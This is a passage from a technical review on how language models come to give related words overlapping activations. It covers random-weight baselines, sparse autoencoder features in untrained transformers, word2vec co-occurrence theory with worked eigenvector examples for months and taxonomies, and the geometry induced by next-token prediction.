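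Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, found a similar dependence on shared tokens using a different method. They trained a model for a few steps on one altered sentence and measured how its predictions changed on others. Weight updates are computed from activations, so an update for one input tends to affect another input more if their activations are similar. In one experiment, they taught RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, to drop the "-er" from a word in one sentence, then tested whether it also became more likely to do so in other sentences. The words were either comparatives, such as "taller", or nouns, such as "teacher".

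In the untrained model, the change spread only between words that shared a token. For these words, the log-odds of dropping the ending rose by an average of 2.6 when the two words were in the same class and 3.3 when they were in different classes. Without a shared token, the log-odds fell by about 0.1. In the trained model, the average rise was 1.7 within a class and almost zero between classes. However, the shared token was part of what the model had to predict, so some of the effect in the untrained model may come from the output weights for that token and not from similar activations.

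Chance similarities between random embeddings can also survive training. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, tracked the embeddings of two models, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. The similarities between word embeddings matched human ratings within about 10,000 of Pythia's more than 140,000 training steps. But when they divided the 1,000 most frequent words into groups of 100 by frequency, only the most frequent group lost all correlation with its random starting geometry. A small part of the cosine similarity between two less common words may therefore be left over from random initialization, which has nothing to do with their meanings.

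### Related pairs and synonyms

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit tested 12 pairs of concepts with related topics and 12 pairs of synonyms. The members of each pair were worded differently, so shared word fragments could not easily explain any similarity between them. The test compared the pairs' cosine similarities with a null distribution at five layers of each model, and corrected for the number of tests.

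| Model | Related pairs | Synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, trained | Significant at all five layers | Significant at all five layers |
| Qwen2-0.5B, trained | Significant at all five layers | Significant at the last layer, not at middle layers |
| FLAN-T5-base, trained | Significant at the first and last layers | Significant at the last layer, not at middle layers |
| Phi-3-mini, trained | Borderline at layers 8 to 32 | Not significant at middle layers |
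| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, untrained | Never significant | Never significant |

None of the 20 tests in the last row came close to significance, as we would expect if related words start with independent embeddings.

The experiment is too small to establish this by itself. With only 12 pairs, a test can easily miss a real difference, and most of the synonym tests on the trained Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 also found no difference. An untrained model's failure is informative mainly where its trained version passed the same test, which happened in at least nine of the 20 cases. Those nine cases are not independent, because they reuse the same words at different layers. The experiment also did not include an untrained Mistral, the only model with consistent results for synonyms.

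Cárdenas Piepereit also measured how similarly Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 arrange the same concepts, and found that the effect of training depended on the measure. At middle layers, CKA was about 0.01 between the trained models and about 0.8 between the untrained ones. Nearest-neighbour agreement was higher between the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30, than between the untrained ones, at 0.05 to 0.06.

The high CKA of the untrained models probably doesn't mean that the same concepts are related in each of them. Suppose that 50 inputs have nearly perpendicular activations of length 1 in two networks with 800 dimensions each. Both Gram matrices then have 1s on the diagonal and small random numbers everywhere else. CKA includes the diagonals, which match perfectly, so it is about 0.94. Nearest-neighbour agreement ignores them and depends on the ranking of the small random numbers, so it is at chance.

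For the trained models, Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few dimensions with extremely large values. If one input has a huge activation in the first network and a different input has one in the second, the largest entries in the two Gram matrices are in different places. CKA is then close to zero even if the similarities among all the other inputs are the same in both networks. Nearest-neighbour agreement is less sensitive to such outliers because each input's set of neighbours has equal weight in the score. It is the better guide here, though these figures come from a single pair of models.

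### Interpretable features in random networks

If random weights know nothing about meaning, it is surprising that researchers can find apparently meaningful features in them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

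| Version | Embeddings | Weights in the layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original random starting values | Pythia's original random starting values |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained values | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained values |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained values |
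| Noise control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

For each of 100 features from each SAE, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and explained what activates it. A language model then used the explanation to predict whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

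In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, also found a clear gap between trained and random networks, but it used a transformer with only one layer.

The features were quite different. In one layer of the Step 0 network, a feature responded to the token "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. The automatic explanation began by describing nouns for people who train others, which doesn't fit the shoes. In the network with trained embeddings and random layers, a feature responded to "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". In the re-randomised network whose embeddings were also random, another responded to "Stark" in "Starkville"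 and "Tony Stark". These features respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning in context.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that responds to only one token and grows as the activity spreads over more of them. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. In the random models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its explanation tended to work, but the trained models had some features that responded to many tokens and were still easy to explain.

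Other work on trained models fits this pattern. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of the features that respond to a single word and its variants are in layer 0, according to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026).

A random network can have single-token features because random matrices preserve sparse sums. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a matrix W gives

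W(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …) = f₁(Ww₁) + f₂(Ww₂) + …

The directions change, but the strengths stay the same, and an SAE can learn the new directions. Token embeddings are an extreme case, because only one of about 50,000 tokens is present at each position. The residual stream also carries each embedding forward directly.

Random nonlinear layers may add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a random two-layer MLP, and for both, SAEs needed fewer active features to reconstruct the outputs than the inputs. They don't settle whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it. But sparsity alone doesn't make a feature interpretable. The noise control kept all the trained layers, but its features were almost impossible to explain because no token had a consistent vector.

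An untrained transformer can therefore produce an interpretable feature just by keeping different tokens distinguishable. Passages that contain "Security" are often about similar things, so a description of their topic can predict when the feature is active, even if the feature responds only to the token. Board games may be different. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that any particular concept is rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare in games.

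SAEs on trained networks also find some features that track little more than a string of letters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from one layer of the trained GPT-2, each from a different random start. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in another about 75% of the time. The features that almost never reappeared were more often tied to surface patterns. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the features that almost always reappeared.

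Trained and random networks differ more clearly in the connections between their features than in their interpretability scores. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained one SAE on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, then calculated how strongly each active output feature depended on each active input feature. More of these dependencies were close to zero in the trained network than in the random one. The difference was small for ordinary SAEs but much larger for SAEs trained to make the dependencies sparse.

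### Features shared by many words

A feature for a single token doesn't make related words overlap. Excess overlap between "January" and "February" would require a feature that responds to both, such as "month".

In the version with trained embeddings and random layers, however, "January" and "February" can start out with similar vectors. The ReLU calculation in the previous section implies that random layers would preserve some of this similarity but shrink the gap between related and unrelated pairs. If related words still overlapped more than unrelated ones deep in the network, that would show that trained embeddings are enough to produce the excess overlap. Heap and colleagues examined this network's features but not the cosines between related words, so their results don't show how much similarity survives.

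Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked directly for features that many related words share. They took 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, each with up to 50 example words, and fed the words to the model one at a time. For each dimension of the residual stream, they compared p⁺, the share of the concept's words with a positive value, with p⁻, the share among the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is

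(1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2

A score of 0.5 means that the sign carries no information about the concept, and a concept counts as detectable if its best dimension reaches 0.75. In the trained models, almost every concept passed. With random weights, the results were very different:

| Model | Detectable, trained | Detectable, random weights | Average best score, random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
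| Qwen 3.5-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 168 of 171 | 11 of 175 | 0.68 |

The random scores are above 0.5 because each is the highest among thousands of dimensions, and some dimension will always fit a set of words by luck. When Nalagatla and colleagues tested random sets of 50 tokens on the trained models, the best dimension scored no higher than about 0.63–0.65 in 95% of cases. The untrained Qwen and Gemma models score below this level, so they show no sign of concepts.

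Mistral is slightly above it. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that similarities between input embeddings pass through the random layers, and that the effect is stronger in Mistral because of its small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. But independent random embeddings are, on average, no more similar for related concepts than for unrelated ones, so this explanation works only if the words share tokens or the embeddings are not fully random.

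Small samples are a more likely cause. A smaller vocabulary contains fewer of a concept's example words as single tokens, so some concepts may have only a few usable words. Suppose a concept has 12, and each dimension is positive for half of the vocabulary. The chance that a dimension has the same sign for all 12 words is 2/2¹² = 1/2,048. Mistral has 4,096 dimensions, so about two will do so by chance, and each will score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, exactly the threshold. Nalagatla and colleagues used only one set of random weights per model. Repeating the test with several sets would show whether the same 11 concepts pass each time.

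## How do word statistics make related words overlap?

Since random weights contain no information about months, any excess overlap between "January" and "February" must come from the text a model trains on. That text shows which words tend to appear near each other, though it contains few explicit statements that two words are related. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. For example, "January" and "February" often appear near "snow" and "winter", while "gravel" appears near "road" and "sand".

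We can most easily see how such patterns produce geometry by looking at word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word. It has no layers, ignores word order, and learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Researchers can therefore calculate its vectors from these counts, then check whether a transformer arranges the same words in the same way.

### From counts to inner products

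Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from chance:

PMI = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Word2vec learns to distinguish real pairs of nearby words from random pairs. Each real pair pushes the inner product x of the two words' vectors up, and each random pair pushes it down. With one random pair for every real pair, the average loss for words i and j is

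Pᵢⱼ log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + PᵢPⱼ log(1 + eˣ)

The two pushes balance when eˣ = Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ, so the best inner product is exactly the PMI. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) credits Levy and Goldberg (2014) with connecting word2vec to PMI.

PMI is awkward to work with because it is minus infinity for words that never appear together. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small x. Apart from a constant, the loss for one pair becomes

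−½(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)x + ⅛(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)x²

This is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

M* is 0 for two words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that co-occur three times as often, and −2 for words that never co-occur. It can't exceed 2. When words co-occur at close to the chance rate, M* is nearly the same as PMI. At 1.5 times that rate, for example, M* is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41. Models trained with the approximate loss learned in much the same way as word2vec and did about as well on downstream tasks.

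With 25,000 words and only a few hundred dimensions, the inner products can't all equal their targets. The best compromise uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word, such that multiplying M* by the list gives back the same list times a constant, its eigenvalue. The whole table is a sum of these patterns:

M* = λ₁φ₁φ₁ᵀ + λ₂φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …

In each term, the entry for two words is the product of their numbers in the pattern, times the eigenvalue λ. A pattern with a positive eigenvalue therefore makes words with the same sign more similar and words with opposite signs less similar. A model with d dimensions minimizes squared error by keeping the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. A word's coordinate for each pattern is √λ times its number in that pattern. According to Karkada and colleagues, word2vec-like models learn these directions one at a time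 during training.

### A vocabulary of four words

Suppose the only words are "January", "February", "gravel" and "sand". M* is 1 for each word with itself, 0.8 for the two months, 0.8 for the two materials, and 0.1 for a month with a material. The four eigenvectors, before scaling to length 1, are:

| January | February | gravel | sand | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
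| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

With four dimensions, the model can reproduce M* exactly. The cosine is then 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs.

With two dimensions, only the patterns with eigenvalues 2.0 and 1.6 remain. "January" and "February" both get the vector (0.71, 0.63), while "gravel" and "sand" both get (0.71, −0.63). The cosine within each pair rises to 1. The cosine between words from different pairs is (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.11, almost the same as before, so the excess overlap grows from 0.70 to 0.89.

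The third pattern was the only one that told the two months apart. Its eigenvalue is small because "January" and "February" have almost the same row in M*, so giving them the same vector causes little error. Limited space thus merges words that the text uses in similar ways, before it merges words with different uses. (In transformers, superposition has further consequences when features are correlated.)

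Two words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts have an M* of 0, and with enough dimensions their vectors are perpendicular. Co-occurrence statistics can therefore explain excess overlap, but not why unrelated words would have cosines of 0.5.

### The months as a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) calculated M* for the 25,000 most frequent words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, counting pairs up to 16 words apart. M* for a pair of months depended almost entirely on the time between them. June and July had about the same value as January and February, and the value fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The paper calls this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes M*.

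The symmetry determines the eigenvectors. Give each month the height of a wave that completes one cycle per year, and multiply this list by the month part of M*. Each month's new value is a weighted sum of the heights of all the months, with weights that depend only on how far away they are. Every month uses the same weights, so the result is the same wave with a different height, which makes the wave an eigenvector. A cosine wave and a sine wave share the same eigenvalue. Together they give month number m coordinates proportional to

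(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

These are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart. In the circle's plane, "January" has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "February", 0 with "April" and −1 with "July". Waves with two or more cycles per year are also eigenvectors, but they have smaller eigenvalues if M* falls exponentially. They bend the circle into a saddle.

The word vectors from Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, both formed this circle. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "The month of the year is January", took the activations at the last token, and projected them onto their main directions of variation. The theory predicts an open curve with ripples for the years from 1700 to 2020, which do not wrap around, and both kinds of vector followed it. The US states formed a rough map, as we would expect if nearby states co-occur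 more often.

Some of Gemma's geometry came from its tokenizer rather than from co-occurrence. The tokenizer splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. For the states, the largest direction separated two-token names such as "New York" from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left that direction out of their comparison.

Karkada and colleagues subtracted the average of the months before plotting the circle, which removes everything the months have in common. The match with Gemma is therefore evidence about why "January" is closer to "February" than to "July", but not about why months are closer to each other than to "gravel". M* could also explain this, since months co-occur with each other more than with "gravel", but the published comparison doesn't test it.

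The theory also usually fails to predict the absolute scale of the waves from the raw table, although it gets their relative strengths right. This is because the real M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and word2vec, which learns two vectors per word, ends up treating the negative ones as if they were positive. So we can't yet predict from Wikipedia's word statistics how high the cosine between two months should be, even in a word2vec model.

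### Removing the pairs of months

It would be natural to attribute the circle to phrases such as "from January to February". To test this, Karkada and colleagues removed the information about which months appear together. They describe this as deleting all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the table instead of the text. They set every month–month entry of M* to 0, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left all other entries alone. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products of their vectors even came close to the entries that the researchers had erased. ("May", which is also a verb, played no part in defining the circle.)

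The rest of the vocabulary still contained the information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". Many words vary with the seasons like this, and together they produce eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

A model with few dimensions can partly restore an entry that has been erased from M*. Suppose M* covers two winter months and ten other winter words, and every entry is 1 except those of the two months with themselves and with each other, which are set to 0. The largest eigenvalue is 11.7. If the model has only one dimension and uses it for the corresponding eigenvector, the inner product of the two months' vectors is 0.75 instead of 0. With 100 other winter words, it is 0.96. The months get similar vectors because they co-occur with the same words, and one dimension is too few to also represent the 0 between them. A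 model with enough dimensions to reproduce M* exactly would preserve the 0.

The same reasoning applies to the full vocabulary, where the edit changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, while the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words. Karkada and colleagues showed in an idealised model that the edit's effect on the word vectors vanishes as the vocabulary grows.

They also rebuilt the circle from a table of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month–month entries erased. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not restore the order. The researchers had picked the seasonal words for their similarity to the month vectors, so it is not surprising that those words worked. But the number words' failure shows that frequent words don't help unless they vary with the seasons. Larger sets of randomly chosen words did help, though more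 slowly.

In word vectors, "king" − "man" + "woman" is often close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives this from a model in which each word has several discrete attributes, such as gender, that independently affect which words appear around it. The analogies remained when the researchers removed the co-occurrences between the words in the analogy, or even most of the vocabulary.

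These results support the original distributional hypothesis. Two words can get similar vectors without appearing together if they appear with the same other words. However, this evidence comes from word vectors. Karkada and colleagues did not train a transformer on text without month pairs, so we don't know whether its activations would be equally robust.

### Birds, fish and other animals

Months differ along a scale, but many related words belong to the same category. WordNet, a database of English, links each noun to more general ones, such as "bird" to "animal". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, counted the links between pairs of nouns and compared them with M* from Wikipedia. On average, M* fell with the number of links d roughly as

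f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for one link, 0.17 for two, 0.05 for three and 0.01 for four.

Consider a tree with "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, "bird" and "fish" below "animal", and "flower" and "tree" below "plant". "Bird" and "fish" are two links apart, while "bird" and "flower" are four links apart. If we fill in a table for the seven words from the formula, the four largest eigenvalues belong to these patterns:

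| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- |
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| "Animal", "bird" and "fish" against "plant", "flower" and "tree" | 2.71 |
| "Bird" against "fish" | 1.80 |
| "Flower" against "tree" | 1.80 |

The broad division comes before the fine ones. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds in any tree with a fixed number of branches at every node, as long as M* is positive and falls with distance. A model with two dimensions would separate animals from plants but give "bird" and "fish" the same vector, as it merged the two months in the four-word example.

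The researchers tested the theory on a transformer using the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one in the months experiment. They sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words such as "organism" and "cognition". For each tree, they compared the main directions in the real vectors with those the formula predicts. The match was much better than for shuffled words, both in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma's unembeddings. It was also better than in a stricter comparison that kept each tree's 15 vectors but assigned them to the wrong places in the tree. Here the researchers first subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary, so the overlap shared by all tokens can't account for the result.

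An unembedding row, though, is a fixed vector for one token, which makes it the part of a transformer most similar to word2vec. The theory so far has weaker support in the activations. At the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the match was still better than for shuffled words, but much weaker than in the unembeddings. Nava and Wyart used only bare words such as "Cat" as prompts and tried only one layer per model, so other prompts or layers may give a better match.

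### Does hierarchical geometry serve a function?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, explain the same kind of structure by what it allows a model to do. They start from the idea that moving along a concept's direction should change the concept without affecting unrelated ones. Changing "bird" to "fish" should leave the probability that the word refers to an animal the same. This works if

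bird vector = animal vector + a perpendicular refinement

and likewise for "fish". The two would then overlap because both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 WordNet concepts, and the refinements were approximately perpendicular.

Nava and Wyart ran the same test on artificial vectors built only from the formula for f(d). The refinements in these vectors were also close to perpendicular. Nava and Wyart concluded that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern, without a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

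But the pattern may not require co-occurrence either. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. A simplified version of the test shows how that can happen. Suppose a category's vector is the average of the vectors of its words. There are 100 animal words, including ten birds, and all 100 word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so they contain no information about meaning. The animal vector has a squared length of 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100. Its inner product with the bird vector is 10 × (1/10)(1/100) = 1/100 as well. Therefore

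(bird − animal)·animal = 1/100 − 1/100 = 0

The refinement is exactly perpendicular only because the birds are a subset of the animals. If we replace "animal" with an unrelated category of 100 words, the cosine becomes −0.30, so a comparison with shuffled categories would also appear to confirm the hierarchy.

The perpendicular refinements are thus weak evidence for both accounts. Nava and Wyart's comparison of main directions is more informative, because word vectors unrelated to meaning would match the predicted directions no better than shuffled words do. The comparison supports a statistical origin, but a geometry that comes from word statistics can still be useful to the model, and training might strengthen it for that reason. Nava and Wyart think function doesn't drive the geometry, but their experiments show only that it doesn't have to.

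### How much of a transformer's geometry do pair counts explain?

If word2vec and a transformer arrange the months in the same circle, pair counts are enough to produce that arrangement, but the transformer may have learned it from something else. Seasons affect the words in whole paragraphs, so a model that learned from longer passages could arrive at the same circle without using pair counts.

Word2vec has a single vector for the month "May" and the verb "may", which puts "May" in the wrong place relative to the circle of months. Gemma 2 2B has the same problem at every layer if the prompt is just "May". When "May" follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. A fixed vector can't adjust to context in this way, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover it.

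Studies of months and taxonomies also select words for which one relation dominates. For a broader sample, we can turn to Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, who compared the activations of eight language models for 5,000 common nouns with several other measures of similarity. Two came from the models' own behaviour in word-association tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model chose the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. In free association, it produced five words of its own. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar answers. Another measure was the cosine between FastText vectors, which come from a relative of word2vec that also uses the letters in a word. The researchers subtracted the average activation, then calculated correlations over 500,000 pairs of nouns:

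| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with a model's activations |
| --- | --- |
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.20 means that FastText accounts for about 4% of the variance in the cosines, compared with 55% for the other models. Transformers evidently share a lot that FastText lacks. But most random pairs of nouns are unrelated, so these figures depend largely on small differences between unrelated words. Nearest neighbours are more relevant to excess overlap. On average, 15% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the activations were also among its five nearest in FastText, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. For the other models, the figure was 51%.

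Pair statistics partly predict which words are close in a transformer. They could predict more than FastText does, since FastText learned from different text and compresses the counts in its own way. The association tasks can't separate the causes, because a model's answers depend on the same activations, but they suggest that the similarities matter for what a model does. Schiekiera and colleagues think free association did worse mainly because open-ended answers rarely coincide, which leaves little data for comparing two words.

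Co-occurrence may also matter more early in training than later. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on transcripts of conversations with children. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech. For each of 100 nouns, such as "book", they measured how much more the noun's scene token helped the model predict its spoken token than another object's scene token did. They then tested how well the number of 512-token stretches of training text containing both of the noun's tokens predicted this benefit. The counts explained increasingly more of the variation between nouns early in training but less later, even as the benefit kept growing.

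Wu and colleagues traced the later gains to attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, that carry information from the scene token to the position where the model predicts the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, switching off these heads raised the average surprisal of the correct word (the negative log of its probability) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 4.76. An LSTM, an older type of network without attention, showed the opposite pattern, with the counts explaining its results increasingly well but the scene tokens hardly improving its predictions. The same text statistics can therefore affect different architectures differently.

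This is good evidence that transformers learn more than a list of which tokens appear together, but weaker evidence against word statistics in general. If a few hundred examples are enough to learn the link between two tokens, counts won't predict which nouns do best once every noun has that many examples, even though the model learned all the links from co-occurrence. Wu and colleagues also measured predictions rather than the similarity of activations, and they counted only direct pairings of the two tokens. The months experiment showed that two words can become similar through the other words they appear with. A transformer is trained to predict the next token from the whole context, which involves the order and combination of words as well as their pair counts.

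## How does learning to predict the next token bring contexts together?

The activation at "January" represents the whole context, which is the text up to and including that word. Training adjusts this activation to improve the next-token prediction, so contexts with similar likely next tokens tend to get similar activations.

### The pull on one activation

Let h be the final activation at some position, and let uᵢ be the row of the unembedding matrix W that belongs to token i. The model gives token i the score uᵢ·h and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is −log pₖ if token k actually comes next. Written out, this is

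loss = −uₖ·h + log Σ exp(uᵢ·h)

and its gradient with respect to h is

Σ pᵢuᵢ − uₖ = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for token k and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so it pulls h towards the row of W for the token that came next and away from the average of all rows, weighted by p. If a context occurs many times and q lists the fraction of times each token follows it, the average pull is Wᵀ(q − p).

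Suppose there are ten tokens, their rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and the model starts by giving each token a probability of 0.1. After "In January, expect", the next token is "snow" half the time and "rain" half the time. The pull on this context is then 0.4 along the rows for "snow" and "rain", and −0.1 along the other eight. We can compare it with the pulls on three other contexts:

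| Context | Equally likely next tokens | Cosine with the January pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "In February, expect" | "snow", "rain" | 1 |
| "The road is covered in" | "snow", "gravel" | 0.38 |
| "The truck is carrying" | "gravel", "sand" | −0.25 |

Training also moves each token's unembedding row towards the activations that precede it, so if "snow" and "sleet" follow similar contexts, their rows become similar. Training then moves the activations for a context that leads to "snow" and one that leads to "sleet" in similar directions, even though the two contexts share no continuation.

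### Which tokens follow, and how often

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out where these pulls move the activations if training continues until the loss is as low as the data allow. They ignored the architecture and treated each distinct context's activation as a vector that training can place anywhere.

Suppose "snow" follows a context 90% of the time and "rain" follows it the other 10%. The model predicts these frequencies when its score for "snow" is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than its score for "rain". A token that never follows the context should have a probability of zero, which the model can only approach by continually lowering that token's score relative to the others. The part of the activation that separates possible from impossible tokens therefore grows without limit, while the part that encodes the frequencies stays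 finite. Eventually, the direction of the activation depends only on which tokens follow the context, not on how often they do.

If another context has the same two continuations with their frequencies reversed, the first training updates in the ten-token example pull the two contexts in directions with a cosine of only 0.11. According to the theory, the cosine between their activations approaches 1 as training continues, which Zhao and colleagues call subspace collapse.

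They also propose a shortcut for predicting the other cosines. For each context, we write a 1 for every token that ever follows it and a 0 for every other token, then subtract the list's average from each entry. The cosine between two contexts' lists approximates the cosine between their activations. In the ten-token example, this gives the same values as the table because the continuations there are equally likely.

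The predictions matched the similarity tables of two small transformers well. One had four layers and was trained on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The other had 12 layers and was trained on 100 stories. Contexts with the same set of continuations had closely aligned activations, and those with no continuation in common had low similarity. But the theory assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens and that training almost reaches the lowest possible loss. Large language models meet neither condition. In real text, the set of tokens that never follow a context also depends partly on chance, since a larger sample would contain more continuations.

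Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, derives a related result without assuming training has run to this limit. The difference between two tokens' scores is (uᵢ − uⱼ)·h, so if their rows are close, the ratio of their probabilities is nearly the same in every context. By Bayes' rule, the two tokens must then occur in nearly the same mix of contexts. Wang proves that if predictions are accurate, distances between rows track differences between these mixes, though the error can be larger for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between these distances and differences was 0.79.

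### Broad categories first

The table of continuations also contains categories that are not explicit in any single context. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns. These patterns are like the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table M*, except that each has one list of numbers for the tokens and another for the contexts. Each pattern's singular value measures its strength.

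Zhao and Thrampoulidis used sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separated animals such as "dog" and "shark" from plants such as "apple" and "tulip". It also separated contexts about hunting in groups from those about using sunlight for food. The next pattern separated mammals from other animals. Combining the signs of several patterns let them pick out successively finer groups, such as animals, then mammals, then cats.

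An exact solution for a simple two-layer network with a squared-error loss suggests that a model learns the strongest patterns first. In that network, a weak pattern at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its singular value. If one pattern has twice the singular value of another, it grows about 1,000-fold in the time the other grows 32-fold. A model that has learned only the division between animals and plants cannot distinguish "dog" from "shark", so the overlap between their activations should be greatest early in training and shrink as the model learns finer distinctions.

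### How attention layers form their first associations

Free vectors leave out the layers that have to produce the activations. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated what the weights of attention layers learn first. Their model has no MLPs, and each vocabulary token starts on its own axis, so all tokens are initially perpendicular. The weights start at or near zero. After s training steps with learning rate η, they are approximately a known number times a table of text statistics:

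| Weights | Number | What the text statistics describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output matrix | sη | Which tokens directly follow each token |
| Value matrices, which determine what a head adds to the stream | (sη)²/2 | Which tokens come later in texts that contain a given token, combined with direct successors |
| Attention matrices | (sη)⁴/8 | Which earlier tokens help to predict the next one |

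(The numbers in the last two rows hold for many small steps.)

The order follows from how the gradient travels backwards through the network. The gradient reaches the value matrices through the output matrix, so they can't learn while the output matrix is zero. The attention matrices can't learn until both the output and value matrices are nonzero. When sη is 0.1, the three numbers are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125.

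The value matrices introduce overlap between different tokens. The vector that a head adds for "January" depends on which words tend to come later in the text. If the same words tend to come after "February", the head adds a similar vector for it, even though the two tokens' vectors started out perpendicular.

Im and colleagues also measure how interchangeable two tokens are by whether they follow the same tokens. By this measure, in a collection of simple children's stories, "happy" was associated with "excited", but also with "sad" and "scared". This kind of overlap reflects where words can appear in a sentence, and opposites often appear in the same places.

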